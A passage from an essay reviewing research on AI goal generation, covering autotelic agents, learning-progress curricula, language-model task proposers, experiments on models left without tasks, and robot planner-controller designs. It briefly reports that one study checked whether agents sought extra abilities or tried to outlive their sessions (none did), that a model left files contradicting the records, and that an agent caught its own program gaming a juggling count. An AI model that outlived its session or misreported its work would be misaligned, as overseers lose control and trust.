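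ARTUE, the agent that Molineaux and colleagues built, needed experts to write its rules and could not respond to a situation those rules didn't cover. Powell, Molineaux and Aha therefore built a successor that learns which goals to choose by asking an expert (*Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge*, 2011). A program played the expert in the tests. In a scenario with a storm, an iceberg and a foundering ship, the agent asked about 11 questions over 30 practice runs, and after 15 runs it performed 90% as well as ARTUE. When the expert never criticised its mistakes, the agent sometimes failed completely, because it couldn't correct a wrong assumption it had made early on.

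Learning from an expert removes the need to write rules, but it still relies on the expert to know which goal is right. The approach also depends on surprises, and most surprises in a shop, such as a milk van arriving ten minutes late, call for no new goal. The idea of selling breakfasts could also arise without a surprise, since the morning rush might be just as busy as the system predicted.

### The autotelic loop

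Autotelic agents set themselves goals in order to learn, even when nothing has gone wrong. The name comes from the Greek words for "self" and "end". Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define a goal as a pair:

g = (z, R)

Here z is a compact representation of the goal and R is a function that measures success. If a robot's goal is to push a cube to a spot on a table, z could be the spot's coordinates, and R could return 1 when the cube is within a centimetre of the spot and 0 otherwise.

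The agent observes its situation, samples a goal and chooses its actions using z as one of the inputs. It stores what happened, scores itself using R, and adjusts its behaviour to score better next time. It can also learn from failures by changing the goal afterwards. If the robot tried to push the cube to the left edge of the table but left it in the middle, the attempt is still a good example of how to push a cube there.

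A more advanced agent also updates how it represents goals, tests for success and chooses among goals, but few agents do all of this. Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic if it selects its own goals, even when engineers wrote the list of goals and the tests for success. In most of the work they review, engineers did write them, for example by making every position in a maze a valid goal and measuring success by distance from the goal.

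Some agents learn what a goal can be from images they have already seen, so they can only choose goals that resemble those images. An agent called IMAGINE uses language to go beyond the goals it has met. It recombines their words, so that "grasp a red ball" and "grow a blue plant" could lead to "grow a red plant". This improved its exploration and its ability to handle new goals, but it still couldn't set itself a goal it had no words for.

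### Choosing goals by learning progress

An agent with thousands of possible goals can't practise them all. Some are too easy to teach it anything, and others are impossible. Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, describe an agent that solves this by estimating its learning progress. It regularly tests itself on each type of goal and compares its recent success rate, C, with an earlier one:

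LP = C(now) − C(earlier)

Suppose an agent's success rate has risen from 50% to 52% on one type of goal and from 10% to 30% on another, and has stayed at 0% on a third. Its learning progress is 2, 20 and 0 percentage points. If it divides its practice time in proportion to progress, it spends about 9% on the first type, 91% on the second and none on the third.

Giving the third type no time at all is risky, because it may become learnable once the agent has mastered something else. CURIOUS therefore makes a fraction ε of its choices at random. With N types of goal, the probability of choosing type i is

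p(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε) × |LP(i)| / (|LP(1)| + … + |LP(N)|)

If ε is 0.2, the shares in the example become about 14%, 79% and 7%. The vertical bars mean that the formula ignores the sign of the change, so a fall from 90% to 70% leads to as much practice as a rise from 10% to 30%. This helps the agent notice when it is forgetting something.

CURIOUS controlled a simulated robot arm in a scene with two cubes. It learned to move its gripper, then to push a cube, then to place one in the air, and then to stack them, although nobody had specified that order. When the experimenters introduced a fault that made one cube appear slightly out of place, the agent became less successful at pushing that cube, so it practised more. It needed 43,000 attempts to regain 95% of its earlier performance, compared with 78,000 for an agent that chose goals at random. Its advantage over the random agent grew as the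 experimenters added impossible goals, such as pushing cubes that were out of reach.

The same study provides a little evidence against dividing skills among specialist networks. One network that practised every type of goal mastered the achievable ones in about 250,000 attempts, while a set of separate networks, one per type, took about 450,000, even though they shared their recorded experience. A single network can reuse what it learns about reaching for a cube when it learns to push one.

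The method also works on physical robots. In *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, Forestier et al. gave a humanoid robot no particular target, and it discovered skills that prepared it for harder ones, including using one tool to operate another. The agent in CURIOUS, however, organised its own practice very well, but engineers had defined each type of goal and its test of success.

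### Why novelty is not enough

A simpler approach is to reward an agent for reaching situations that are new to it, or that its world model predicts badly. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding prediction error in 1991, and agents with no other reward have since learned to play many Atari games. But a television showing static constantly produces new, unpredictable pictures, so an agent can keep earning reward just by watching it. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) reports that a noisy television in a simulated maze drastically slowed agents' learning, though some eventually learned to reach the maze's reward consistently.

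Choosing goals of medium difficulty can fail in the same way. An agent that predicts coin tosses will be right half the time however long it practises, so the goal always seems to be of medium difficulty. Choosing goals by measured progress avoids this, because the agent's success rate doesn't improve.

Schmidhuber also proposed rewarding the improvement in a prediction after the world model has learned from it, but a single before-and-after comparison is unreliable. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, train a second network to estimate how much error will remain once the world model has learned all it can. The reward is

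r = e − b

where e is the present error and b is the estimated remainder. Suppose the error is 10 for the static and 6 for an unfamiliar door. If the estimated remainders are 10 and 1, the static earns nothing and the door earns 5, although the static is harder to predict. The second network can learn quickly because it only has to estimate how predictable something is, which is easier than predicting it.

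In a small grid world that mixed learnable and random events, this produced a more accurate world model in less time than rewarding prediction error or visits to rarely visited places. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports a similar benefit from monitoring learning progress. In a test with images of handwritten digits, its reward for both predictable and random changes fell to zero after about 150 steps. An earlier method designed to resist noise took about 400 steps and temporarily favoured one kind of change over the other.

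These worlds are tiny, but the logic should apply to larger ones. However, learning progress shows only what an agent can learn, not whether learning it would be useful. For example, an agent could make steady progress at memorising one telephone directory after another.

### Language models that propose tasks

Language models offered a way to fill this gap because they were trained on a great deal of text about what people find useful or interesting. In 2023 Guanzhi Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to run Voyager, an agent that plays the building game Minecraft. Voyager's automatic curriculum prompts the model for a suitable next task, based on the agent's surroundings, possessions, and past successes and failures. An agent with wood but no tools might be told to make a wooden pickaxe. GPT-4 then writes a program to carry out the task, revises it after errors, and checks whether it succeeded.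 Voyager stores the programs that work in a library for later use.

Voyager found 3.3 times as many distinct items as earlier agents. When the researchers replaced the curriculum that generated its goals with a random order of tasks, the number of items fell by 93%, mostly because the agent kept attempting tasks before it had what it needed. GPT-4 chose the goals in the curriculum, but people had told it to discover as many diverse things as possible, and its training text covered Minecraft extensively. Much of the curriculum's value may have come from GPT-4's knowledge of which items are needed to get others.

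Jenny Zhang and colleagues addressed the telephone-directory problem in 2023 with a method called OMNI. It uses learning progress to find tasks the agent can learn, and a language model to discard those that are only dull variations on what the agent can already do. The combination worked better than learning progress alone. OMNI-EPIC, from 2024, also removed the fixed list of tasks. A language model describes a new task for a simulated robot, such as crossing a row of moving platforms, and writes the code for the environment and the test of success. A model compares the task with similar ones in an archive and rejects it if it isn't interestingly different. If the task passes, the robot trains on it, and the result goes into the archive to guide later proposals.

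Engineers using OMNI-EPIC specify little beyond the simulator, the robot and some starting examples, and they rely on the language model to judge what is interesting. That reliance is a weak point. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) notes that the assumption behind it had gone largely untested, and reports large differences between models and people in a potion-making game.

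A model's judgement of what is interesting can also be shallow. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave Qwen3-4B, a small language model, file-handling tools, a long-term memory and an instruction to set its own tasks. Over several unsupervised runs, it chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs for finding perfect and square numbers. These are stock programming exercises, common in the text that models train on. The agent solved them well, but it often repeated a task because it hadn't recorded that the task was finished. When people suggested more novel tasks, it adjusted its next choice but didn't save the advice, so it soon stopped following it.

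A larger model would probably choose more varied tasks, and some of the repetition happened because the agent didn't remember its earlier tasks. Keeping a record of each task, what the agent did and how it turned out gave the most diverse results. So a goal generator needs a reliable memory even to avoid choosing the same goal twice.

### Training a proposer against a solver

Voyager and OMNI-EPIC use language models without further training. *Absolute Zero*, a 2025 paper by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, instead trains one language model to propose better tasks while it learns to solve them. The model writes a short program and an input, and running the program gives the output. The model must then work out the output, an input that would produce it, or the program itself, given the other two. A computer can check every answer by running code, so nobody has to supply solutions.

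The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's average success rate, s:

reward = 1 − s if s is above 0, and 0 if s is 0

If the solver succeeds in two attempts out of eight, the proposer gets a reward of 0.75. It gets nothing for a puzzle that the solver always or never solves. Randomness could distort this measure of difficulty, but the system accepts only programs that give the same output every time.

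Training raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model on mathematics and programming tests from about 40% to 50%, without any problems written by people. The gains were larger in mathematics than in programming, even though the practice puzzles were about code. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from better goals. In a separate experiment with a related model, training only the solver lowered the score by only 1.4 points compared with training both the solver and the proposer. Most of the benefit evidently came from having a supply of puzzles with checkable answers, which an untrained proposer could already provide.

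The checker also limits the method to problems whose solutions a program can verify quickly. Puzzles about programs suit it perfectly, and mathematics can work if a computer can verify the proofs, but business plans don't suit it.

### Learning to explore before a task arrives

In less tidy environments, an agent often has to find out what is there before it can choose a sensible goal. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents do this without being asked to solve anything. They placed agents in three text-based worlds, one each for household chores, science experiments and crafting, and told them to explore for up to 100 steps. They scored the agents by the share of checkpoints they found, which included important objects, places and ways of using things.

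Qwen3-4B found 28.5% of the checkpoints, but only 18.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning on assigned tasks, so learning to complete tasks had made it worse at exploring. Ye and colleagues then alternated task training with training that rewarded the agent for finding checkpoints. Average success on assigned tasks rose from 73.9% with task training alone to 77.2% with the alternating training, and to 79.5% when the agent could explore first. Exploring first did not help the agent with task training alone, which scored 73.5%, so the gain came from exploring well and not just from having extra steps.

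Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, found 89.5% of the checkpoints without this training, and its notes raised a smaller model's success on the tasks by 8.6 points. A tendency to explore may therefore improve with general ability, in which case a separate goal generator would add less. The smaller models explored better because designers had listed what was worth finding and rewarded them for finding it, but nobody can write such a list for a place that is new to everyone.

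### Who decides what is worth pursuing

| System | Who or what proposes goals | How it tests success | What makes a goal worth choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTUE | An expert's rules | Whether the world matches the goal | The expert's priorities |
| CURIOUS | The agent, from types that engineers defined | Engineers' formulas | Learning progress |
| Voyager | A language model | A language model's judgement | An instruction to discover diverse things |
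| OMNI-EPIC | A language model that writes code | Code from a language model | Learnability and a model's sense of interest |
| Absolute Zero | A language model, within three types of puzzle | Running a program | Difficulty for the solver |

Machines can generate subgoals, as Soar does whenever it reaches an impasse, and they can also generate their own tasks, as Voyager and OMNI-EPIC do. People remain most involved in the last column. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) describes agents left on a simulated island with no task, but even there the instructions in the main runs described the agent as curious and easily bored. An engineer who replaced any of these standards would get a system with different goals, and none of the systems could reject the new standard as worse.

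One reply is that people don't choose their basic drives either. Colas and colleagues point out that evolution shaped human curiosity by favouring reproduction, not any particular future skill. Requiring a machine to invent its own standard from nothing would therefore demand more of it than of a person. This is a good argument against requiring a general AI to create its final aims, but engineers still have to find a standard that works as broadly as human motivation does. Those in the table work mainly in games, simulations and puzzles, and success is hard even to measure elsewhere. Colas and colleagues conclude that people will have to judge whether an agent's inventions are interesting, because nobody can write a test for skills the agent has yet to invent.

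Most of these goal generators rely on learning, which is the more immediate problem for the two-part claim. If the existing modules stay fixed, their success rates will change only by chance, and a generator that uses those changes to measure learning progress will be responding to noise. Voyager kept GPT-4 fixed but added a growing library of programs, while CURIOUS and Absolute Zero changed the networks themselves. An engineer who added one of these generators to finished modules would also have to add a way for the system to learn, which would be a third addition.

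## Which goals language models choose when left to choose

The goal generators described so far were all extra components, such as an expert's rules, a measure of learning progress or a program that asks a language model for its next task. A capable language model would not need them if it picked sensible tasks by itself when given none. Since 2025, several research groups have tested this by running models without a task and recording what they did. Some agents spent 30 hours on projects of their own, while others reread the same files until their time ran out.

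### Thirteen agents on an island

In the most elaborate of these experiments, published in October 2026, Cloos and colleagues built an agent called Eko by adding a loop, a body and a memory to Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers. They ran it on the model Claude Opus 4.7 and left the assistant itself unchanged. The loop opened each session with the word "Begin". Whenever the assistant stopped, the loop sent "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." The simulated body could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw things in response to typed commands. The memory was a folder of text files, with one for past events and another for knowledge and techniques.

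Eko's body stood on a small island with raised platforms, two high points called the Peak and the Spire, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent received a list of every object's name, position, size and colour, but no pictures. Once an hour the experimenters wiped the assistant's working context and reset the island, so only the files carried over. They had found that after a few hours without a reset, agents became less active and often got stuck doing nothing. Thirteen agents started from identical conditions and each ran for 30 hours without intervention.

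The agents built towers, climbed, laid out pictures on the ground, made up sports and ran experiments. Agent 9 failed to reach the Spire in its first hour. In the second, it discovered that, contrary to its notes, it could put the rock down, and it used the rock as a step to reach the top. It then found that the rock produced new cubes when it landed hard enough, and used some to help spell its name. After accidentally throwing the ring into the sea, it built a heart out of cubes as a memorial.

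Other agents had quite different histories. Agent 13 set out to put a cube on each of the island's eleven flat-topped hills in one session. Agent 12 drew a figure on the ground in 25 consecutive sessions. Each time it checked its list of earlier figures and picked a new one, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat.

The agents also made up their own tests of success, which engineers had to supply for most earlier autotelic agents. Agent 10 wrote a program to juggle two cubes and recorded 50 successful rounds. It then noticed that all 50 had taken 2.4 seconds, although a single throw took about 2.6 seconds to come back down. The program had been grabbing the cubes again before they got away, so the agent struck out the record and started over under stricter rules.

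This variety had limits. Agent 9 spent the second half of its run laying patterns on the ground, a different one every hour, but always with the same twelve cubes, rock and ring.

### What the agents learned from their own notes

After the 30 hours, Cloos and colleagues gave each agent four one-hour tests on a fresh copy of the island. They gave the same tests to 13 newcomers, which used the same model but had blank memory files.

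| Test | Agents with 30 hours' experience | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 62% built more than two; the best built 16 | 15% built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | Similar scores | Similar scores |

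The model hadn't changed, so the experienced agents' advantage must have come from what they had written down. To check this, the experimenters deleted one piece of knowledge from each of three agents' files and repeated every test five times. When agent 2's files no longer mentioned that the rock could produce cubes, it fell from six towers to two on average, the most it could build with twelve cubes. Its scores on the other tests stayed about the same. Agent 1 took 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire using a technique it had discovered, but 19 minutes when that technique was erased from its files.

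That technique was to throw the block mid-jump, which adds the body's upward speed to the block's. Six agents found it, although the designers didn't know their simulator allowed it. An AI coding assistant had written the relevant code and included the effect without being asked.

Notes can also preserve mistakes. Agent 7 had noted that placing cubes on top of each other was unreliable and that it should throw them into position instead. When the experimenters deleted this note, its towers got significantly taller. Agent 12 recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and added a warning not to waste time on it. It never got onto a raised platform in its 30 hours or in the tests, while the other twelve agents all recorded how to do it. An agent that chooses its own goals can make such an error permanent, because it stops choosing goals that would expose the error.

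The tests don't show whether the agents chose well, because no group spent 30 hours on tasks someone else had picked. Any 30 hours of activity on the island might have taught as much. A simple climbing exercise would probably have taught agent 12 more than its 25th drawing did. The deletions involved only three agents, selected by the experimenters, so they show that a skill can be stored in notes but not how often this happens.

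Still, Eko suggests a simple way to meet most goal generators' need for a system that can learn. A folder of text files was enough, without retraining the model. But the folder is a third addition, alongside the goal generator and task coordinator, and it may work only for knowledge that an agent can put into words. The files also kept growing throughout the runs because the agents rarely deleted anything. That is manageable on one small island, but an agent working for years in a changing world would need a way to find the right note and discard outdated ones.

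### How much of the goal generator was in the prompt

Nobody gave Eko a task, but the experimenters wrote a file called SOUL.md that described its character as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring and learning. This description could be a small goal generator, because it gives the agent a standard for choosing what to do next. Voyager's instruction to discover as many diverse things as possible had the same function.

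Cloos and colleagues therefore ran five more agents without this file, and cut their other instructions to a brief note about the folder and how to reach the island. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities, so the agents probably didn't need the description of a curious character. But with only five runs, they could easily have missed a moderate effect, and other hints remained. The knowledge file still had the heading "What I Know and I Can Do" and a request for techniques and hypotheses, including what would confirm or refute each hypothesis. Having to fill in such a file gives an agent a reason to investigate. The island also had plenty to climb and stack.

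The loop's messages also remained, but they didn't force the agents to be active. Some agents in the main experiment repeatedly answered with a single dot while their bodies stood still.

The prompt had much less effect on other models, which is better evidence that it wasn't the main cause of the behavior. Five agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five using Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the full instructions, including SOUL.md. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, none of the Kimi agents recorded laying out a pattern, and only one of the ten recorded reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or tidying their files. They ran inside OpenAI's coding assistant, and the Kimi agents ran inside Moonshot's, so the surrounding program may explain part of the difference.

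Anthropic's models also differed widely from one another. Cloos and colleagues had a language model rate the first ten hours of each run for four signs of play, such as inventing rules and returning to an activity in a new form. The rating model wasn't told which model had produced each run. Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high on each sign as Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, and Sonnet 4.5 scored between them.

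Unlike Eko, the small agent that Nachkov and colleagues built had a separate step for generating tasks. Its instructions also encouraged curiosity, yet it chose stock exercises such as writing a calculator. It explored its folder only when instructed to, and then often got stuck reading the same files. The two agents differed in many ways, but a separate step for choosing goals doesn't make up for a weak model.

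People probably supplied Eko's broad mission, and the model supplied the tasks. The instruction "Do whatever you want" and a file for recording discoveries loosely defined a mission, but neither called for a memorial for a lost ring. Cloos and colleagues didn't test Eko with a different character, such as a cautious or lazy one. If that had changed what the agents did, it would have shown how easily people can replace the standard by which the agents choose.

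### Choosing which potion to learn

The island offers so many possibilities that it is hard to say which choices were good. In March 2026, Molinaro and colleagues published a study of five language models playing a much simpler game, which 175 people had played for an earlier study. The player is an apprentice alchemist, and there are six potions. In each round, the player picks a potion, chooses either two or four ingredients in order, and sees whether the flask fills. Each potion has a fixed recipe, and some recipes help with others. With four ingredients to choose from, a two-ingredient potion has 4 × 3 = 12 possible recipes and a four-ingredient potion has 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24, so a blind guess is right about 8% or 4% of the time, respectively.

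Players completed 12 practice rounds with assigned potions, then 144 rounds in which they could choose freely, and then a surprise test on all six potions. People earned nothing extra for learning the recipes. Each of the five models played 50 times in text, with a complete record of the earlier rounds in its prompt. One of the models, Centaur, was trained on psychology experiments to behave like their human participants.

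| Player | Chose the same potion as in the last round | Correct recipes in free rounds | Correct recipes in the surprise test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 7% | 16% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| Centaur | 35% | 26% | 17% |

Molinaro and colleagues measured the variety of each player's choices by their entropy:

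H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₆ ln p₆)

Each p is the share of free rounds that the player spent on one potion. H is 0 for a player who picks only one potion and ln 6, or about 1.79, for a player who picks all six equally often. People averaged 1.67, Gemini 1.51, and GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 0.12 each. Raising e to the power of H gives a rough number of potions in regular use, which is 5.3 for people, 4.5 for Gemini and 1.1 for the other two.

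GPT-5 typically found an easy recipe and brewed it over and over. It chose a two-ingredient potion 93% of the time, compared with 61% for people. As a result, it succeeded more than twice as often as people in the free rounds, but it learned little else. Its median test score was 17%, which is what a player would get by knowing one of the six recipes and getting the rest wrong.

Sonnet 4.5 also stuck to one potion, but usually without learning to make it. In all 50 games, the potion it chose most often was the first on the list. Centaur, by contrast, switched potions so often that it learned very little.

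Neither GPT-5 nor the people were told to learn every recipe, but most of the people explored widely anyway. GPT-5's prompt described a game in which players create potions, and brewing the same potion 144 times is a reasonable way to do that. GPT-5 also ran at its lowest reasoning setting, which may partly explain its behaviour. Still, handling a vague brief well includes recognising that knowing more recipes might be useful later.

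Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, behaved as if it recognised this. It switched potions about as often as people did and learned almost every recipe. Molinaro and colleagues still count it as different from people, partly because its 50 games were more alike than those of 175 people. That difference matters to psychologists who want to use a model in place of human volunteers, but a general AI doesn't need to vary as much as a group of people. What it learns is more relevant, and by that standard Gemini chose better than people did.

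### Reasoning, personas and a newer model

Poor choices might come from answering too quickly, so Molinaro and colleagues had three of the models reason step by step, in up to 100 words, before each choice. Gemini's choices became more varied, repeating the last potion only 30% of the time, and it scored 100% in the test. Qwen3's repetition fell from 94% to 69%, and its test score doubled to 38%. GPT-5's test score rose only from 22% to 32%, and its repetition rose to 98%. The extra reasoning mainly made GPT-5 more reliable at brewing its chosen potion, which it did correctly in 99% of the free rounds.

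Telling the models to act like university students earning course credit had even less effect. GPT-5 scored 23% in the test and Qwen3 20%, almost the same as before. Gemini again switched potions more often. Replacing the potions with acrobatic moves or invented words didn't change the general pattern either. Sonnet 4.5's success in free rounds rose from 7% to 45% with the acrobatic moves, but it still repeated its previous goal 96% of the time.

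The researchers also had a newer model, GPT-5.4, play at a higher reasoning setting on a copy of the web page that people had used. It repeated its last potion 84% of the time and scored 18% in the test. It also often repeated its ingredients, even when they had failed. Trouble operating the web page may explain some of this, but GPT-5.4 didn't choose better than GPT-5.

A second game tested when players give up on a goal. Players filled a net with crabs, octopuses or fish, and lost their progress if they switched animals, although switching was sometimes the better choice. People tend to persist too long. GPT-5 persisted even longer, and Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 games, and only once in each. Gemini again behaved much like people, though it may have seen the original human data in training, since that data was public.

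### Agents with nothing to do, and agents in an office

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave agents almost nothing to act on. Each agent had a store of notes and could message a human operator, who answered only when asked. The prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and allowed it to do what it wanted. Szeider ran each of six models three times, for ten cycles per run. The agent's closing note from one cycle started the next.

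In seven of the 18 runs, the agents gave themselves projects. One agent running OpenAI's o3 studied how ants use scent to mark good routes and proposed a "negative" scent to mark bad ones. It worked out the equations and wrote a simulation, but had no way to run it. In four runs, the agents experimented on themselves. For example, an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by reading its notes. In the other seven runs, the agents philosophized about their own nature.

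The choice depended heavily on the model. Agents using GPT-5 and o3 worked on projects in all six runs, and those using Claude Opus 4.1 worked on philosophy in all three, while Grok 4 produced one run of each kind. Szeider attributes this consistency to biases from training. That is plausible, but each model had only three runs, at settings that left little randomness in the output. It's also unsurprising that many agents wrote about themselves, since they had little else to examine.

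Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, put ten models into simulated public-service workplaces, such as a city budget office and a hospital planning its ward staffing. Each workplace was a folder of records with problems for the agent to find, including overdue reviews and gaps in the data. The open-ended prompts included lines like "You have no assigned task." Agents opened the records in 97% of these runs, but produced a document or chose a task in only 18.7%. In 80.3%, they reached the limit of 50 turns or ran out of time without writing any file. When they were asked to summarize the files instead, they produced something 86.0% of the time.

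In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction. Companies train these models to follow instructions, and in a hospital it may well be right to wait for one. Some of the inactivity may reflect this training rather than an inability to find work. But when Kozachek and Srivastava also tried the prompt "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing", nine of the models behaved almost as before. They worked on one of the planted problems in just 3.1% of runs.

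The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers used with this prompt because the older Sonnet 4 was no longer available. It worked on a planted problem in 87% of its runs. Most of the other models were small or old, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, so more capable models may show more initiative. In 35% of its runs, however, Sonnet 4.5 left a file that contradicted the records.

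Activity can also be misleading, because an agent may be busy without having chosen a goal. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced the task description with "xxxx" partway through simulated chores, science exercises and shopping trips. Models could still carry on, some even after noting that the task was missing. The island experiment provides more convincing evidence of chosen goals, because its agents sometimes announced a goal in advance. For instance, Agent 1 said it would circle a monument by hopping between eight cubes without touching the ground, and then did it.

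### Goals written by people and by GPT-4o

In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2026) directly compared the content of goals invented by people and by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They showed 176 people a list of objects in a living room and asked them to invent tasks to pass the time. They gave GPT-4o the same request, with and without each person's values and thinking style in the prompt.

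People suggested a mixture of sports, household jobs, relaxation, games and art. When GPT-4o received the personal profiles, 74% of its tasks were mental or artistic. Relaxation and household activities made up 32% of people's tasks and no more than 5% of the model's. When another person was in the room, 58% of people's tasks involved more than one player, such as a pillow fight, compared with 29% of GPT-4o's tasks without the profiles and 24% with them. People who valued novelty and change invented tasks that other people found more novel and fun, but GPT-4o's tasks didn't show this link when it received the same profiles.

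Yet the 75 raters found GPT-4o's tasks more novel and slightly more fun overall than people's. The comparison may have favoured the model, because raters saw all the tasks people wrote but only the first one GPT-4o wrote for each profile. Even so, GPT-4o's goals differed from people's but weren't obviously worse. The bias would matter more in a household robot, which would be little use if it suggested composing music but never tidying up. Lu and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings strengthens this bias by discouraging dull, ordinary suggestions.

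### Why the results differ, and what a separate generator could add

Newer models have replaced all the leading ones in these studies, even Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 were already out of date when Cloos and colleagues published their results. The older models' failures are therefore weak evidence about what today's best models would do. But a model's age doesn't fully explain its performance, since Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better in the potion game than the newer GPT-5.4.

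The setting matters at least as much. Sonnet 4.5 picked the first potion on the list and stayed with it, yet in the office it usually found a real problem to work on, and on the island it invented games. The office files contained visible problems, while nothing in the potion game showed that one potion was more worth learning than another. Lack of memory can't explain the difference, because the potion game's prompt always included the record of earlier rounds. Some models seem to choose well when the setting suggests a goal, but badly when they have to work out for themselves what would be useful.

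A small separate goal generator might help here. A rule based on learning progress would have moved GPT-5 on from a potion it had mastered, and Sonnet 4.5 from one on which it wasn't improving. Molinaro, Colas and others had previously found that a form of learning progress drives people's choices in the same game. None of these studies tried adding such a rule to a language model. It would take only a few lines of code, but it would be much less useful in an office, where nobody can calculate a success rate after every round.

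Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose their own tasks without a separate goal generator, which counts against the claim that general AI is missing one. For self-chosen tasks, goal generation looks more like a skill that existing models have to different degrees. Where it is poor, a better model might improve it as much as a new module would. This takes the goal generator off the list of missing parts. But choosing what to work on takes the same judgement as much other mental work, so poor choices also cast doubt on the assumption that the existing modules are already competent.

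None of this is evidence that models can form final aims, because people decided that the agents should explore, create potions, pass the time or see what needed doing, and people trained the models whose preferences determined the rest. The agents mostly stayed within those limits. Szeider reports that no agent in any of the 18 runs asked for more abilities or tried to keep running after its session ended.

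## Robots that join separate perception, planning and movement models

Eko, the agent on the island, received a list of every object's name and position, and its simulated body carried out typed commands. A robot in a kitchen has only camera images, and it must turn "pick up the cup" into motor signals that change many times a second. Robots are therefore a test of whether modules for seeing, reasoning and moving are competent and ready to be joined. So far, the reasoning modules are much more capable than the movement modules, and the modules work together best when engineers have trained them to do so.

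A clumsy robot wouldn't rule out general AI, since Chen and colleagues, for example, don't require it to have a body. But the two-part claim assumes that separate systems can already act, so it depends partly on whether they can.

### A slow planner and a fast controller

Many humanoid robots use two models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). One plans the task, and the other, a vision-language-action model (VLA), uses camera images to turn the plan into low-level commands. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, has a planner called Gemini Robotics ER 2 (for "embodied reasoning") and a VLA that can control a humanoid's whole body.

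The main reason for the split is speed. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Physical Intelligence's VLA, π0, takes 73 milliseconds to produce a full second of movement. It has 3.3 billion parameters, while a model like GPT-6 Astra is estimated to have trillions, and Astra has to pause for seconds to work out its next movement. A small model can react quickly when a cup slips, but it is worse at planning long jobs and adapting to new places.

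*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a demonstration in which someone asks the humanoid Apollo 2 to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, carries it a few steps to the shelves and puts it in the bin. If both models share this job, the planner finds the can and the bin in the camera images and splits the task into steps. It then calls the VLA as a tool, with a short instruction such as "pick up the watering can". The VLA works out from its own view of the scene how far the robot should bend and where its fingers should go.

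The planner needs to send little else to the VLA. It follows the work on video and decides whether to move on, retry the step or ask a person for help. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) calls knowing when a task is done one of the hardest challenges in robotics. ER 2 sorted video frames into five levels of progress with 57.4% accuracy, compared with about 20% for guessing. It was much better at finding the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy. Its average timing error was 0.96 seconds, which is still long enough to overfill a small cup.

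This arrangement partly answers Brooks's objection that descriptions leave out details, because both models can see the scene. The instruction doesn't need to mention that the can is half full if the VLA can see the water. But if the owner has told the planner that the handle is loose, the VLA will probably still lift the can by its handle unless the planner includes that warning in the instruction.

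### From SayCan to Gemini Robotics

Michael Ahn and colleagues at Google built an early version of this design, SayCan, in 2022. A language model could already work out that cleaning up a spill starts with finding a rag, but it had no way to tell what the robot could do from where it stood. SayCan therefore chose from a fixed list of skills, and combined the language model's opinion of each skill with a learned estimate of its chance of success:

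score = P(the skill is a useful next step) × P(the skill succeeds from here)

Suppose someone has spilled a drink, and the language model gives "pick up the sponge" 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3. No sponge is in view, so the robot's estimated chance of success is 0.05 for picking one up and 0.9 for finding one. Multiplying each pair of numbers gives scores of 0.025 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge. Once it has found one, the estimate for picking it up rises, and so does that skill's score.

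In a mock kitchen, SayCan planned correctly for 84% of 101 instructions and carried out 74%. Without the estimates of success, only 67% of its plans were correct. The estimates gave the planner only one number per skill, but they prevented about half of the bad plans. When the researchers gave whole instructions directly to a movement network, without a language model to split them up, it completed at most 9%. A coordinator was worth adding here because the movement network couldn't handle long instructions by itself. In a real kitchen, SayCan planned almost as well (81%) but completed only 60% of the instructions, so movement was the weaker part.

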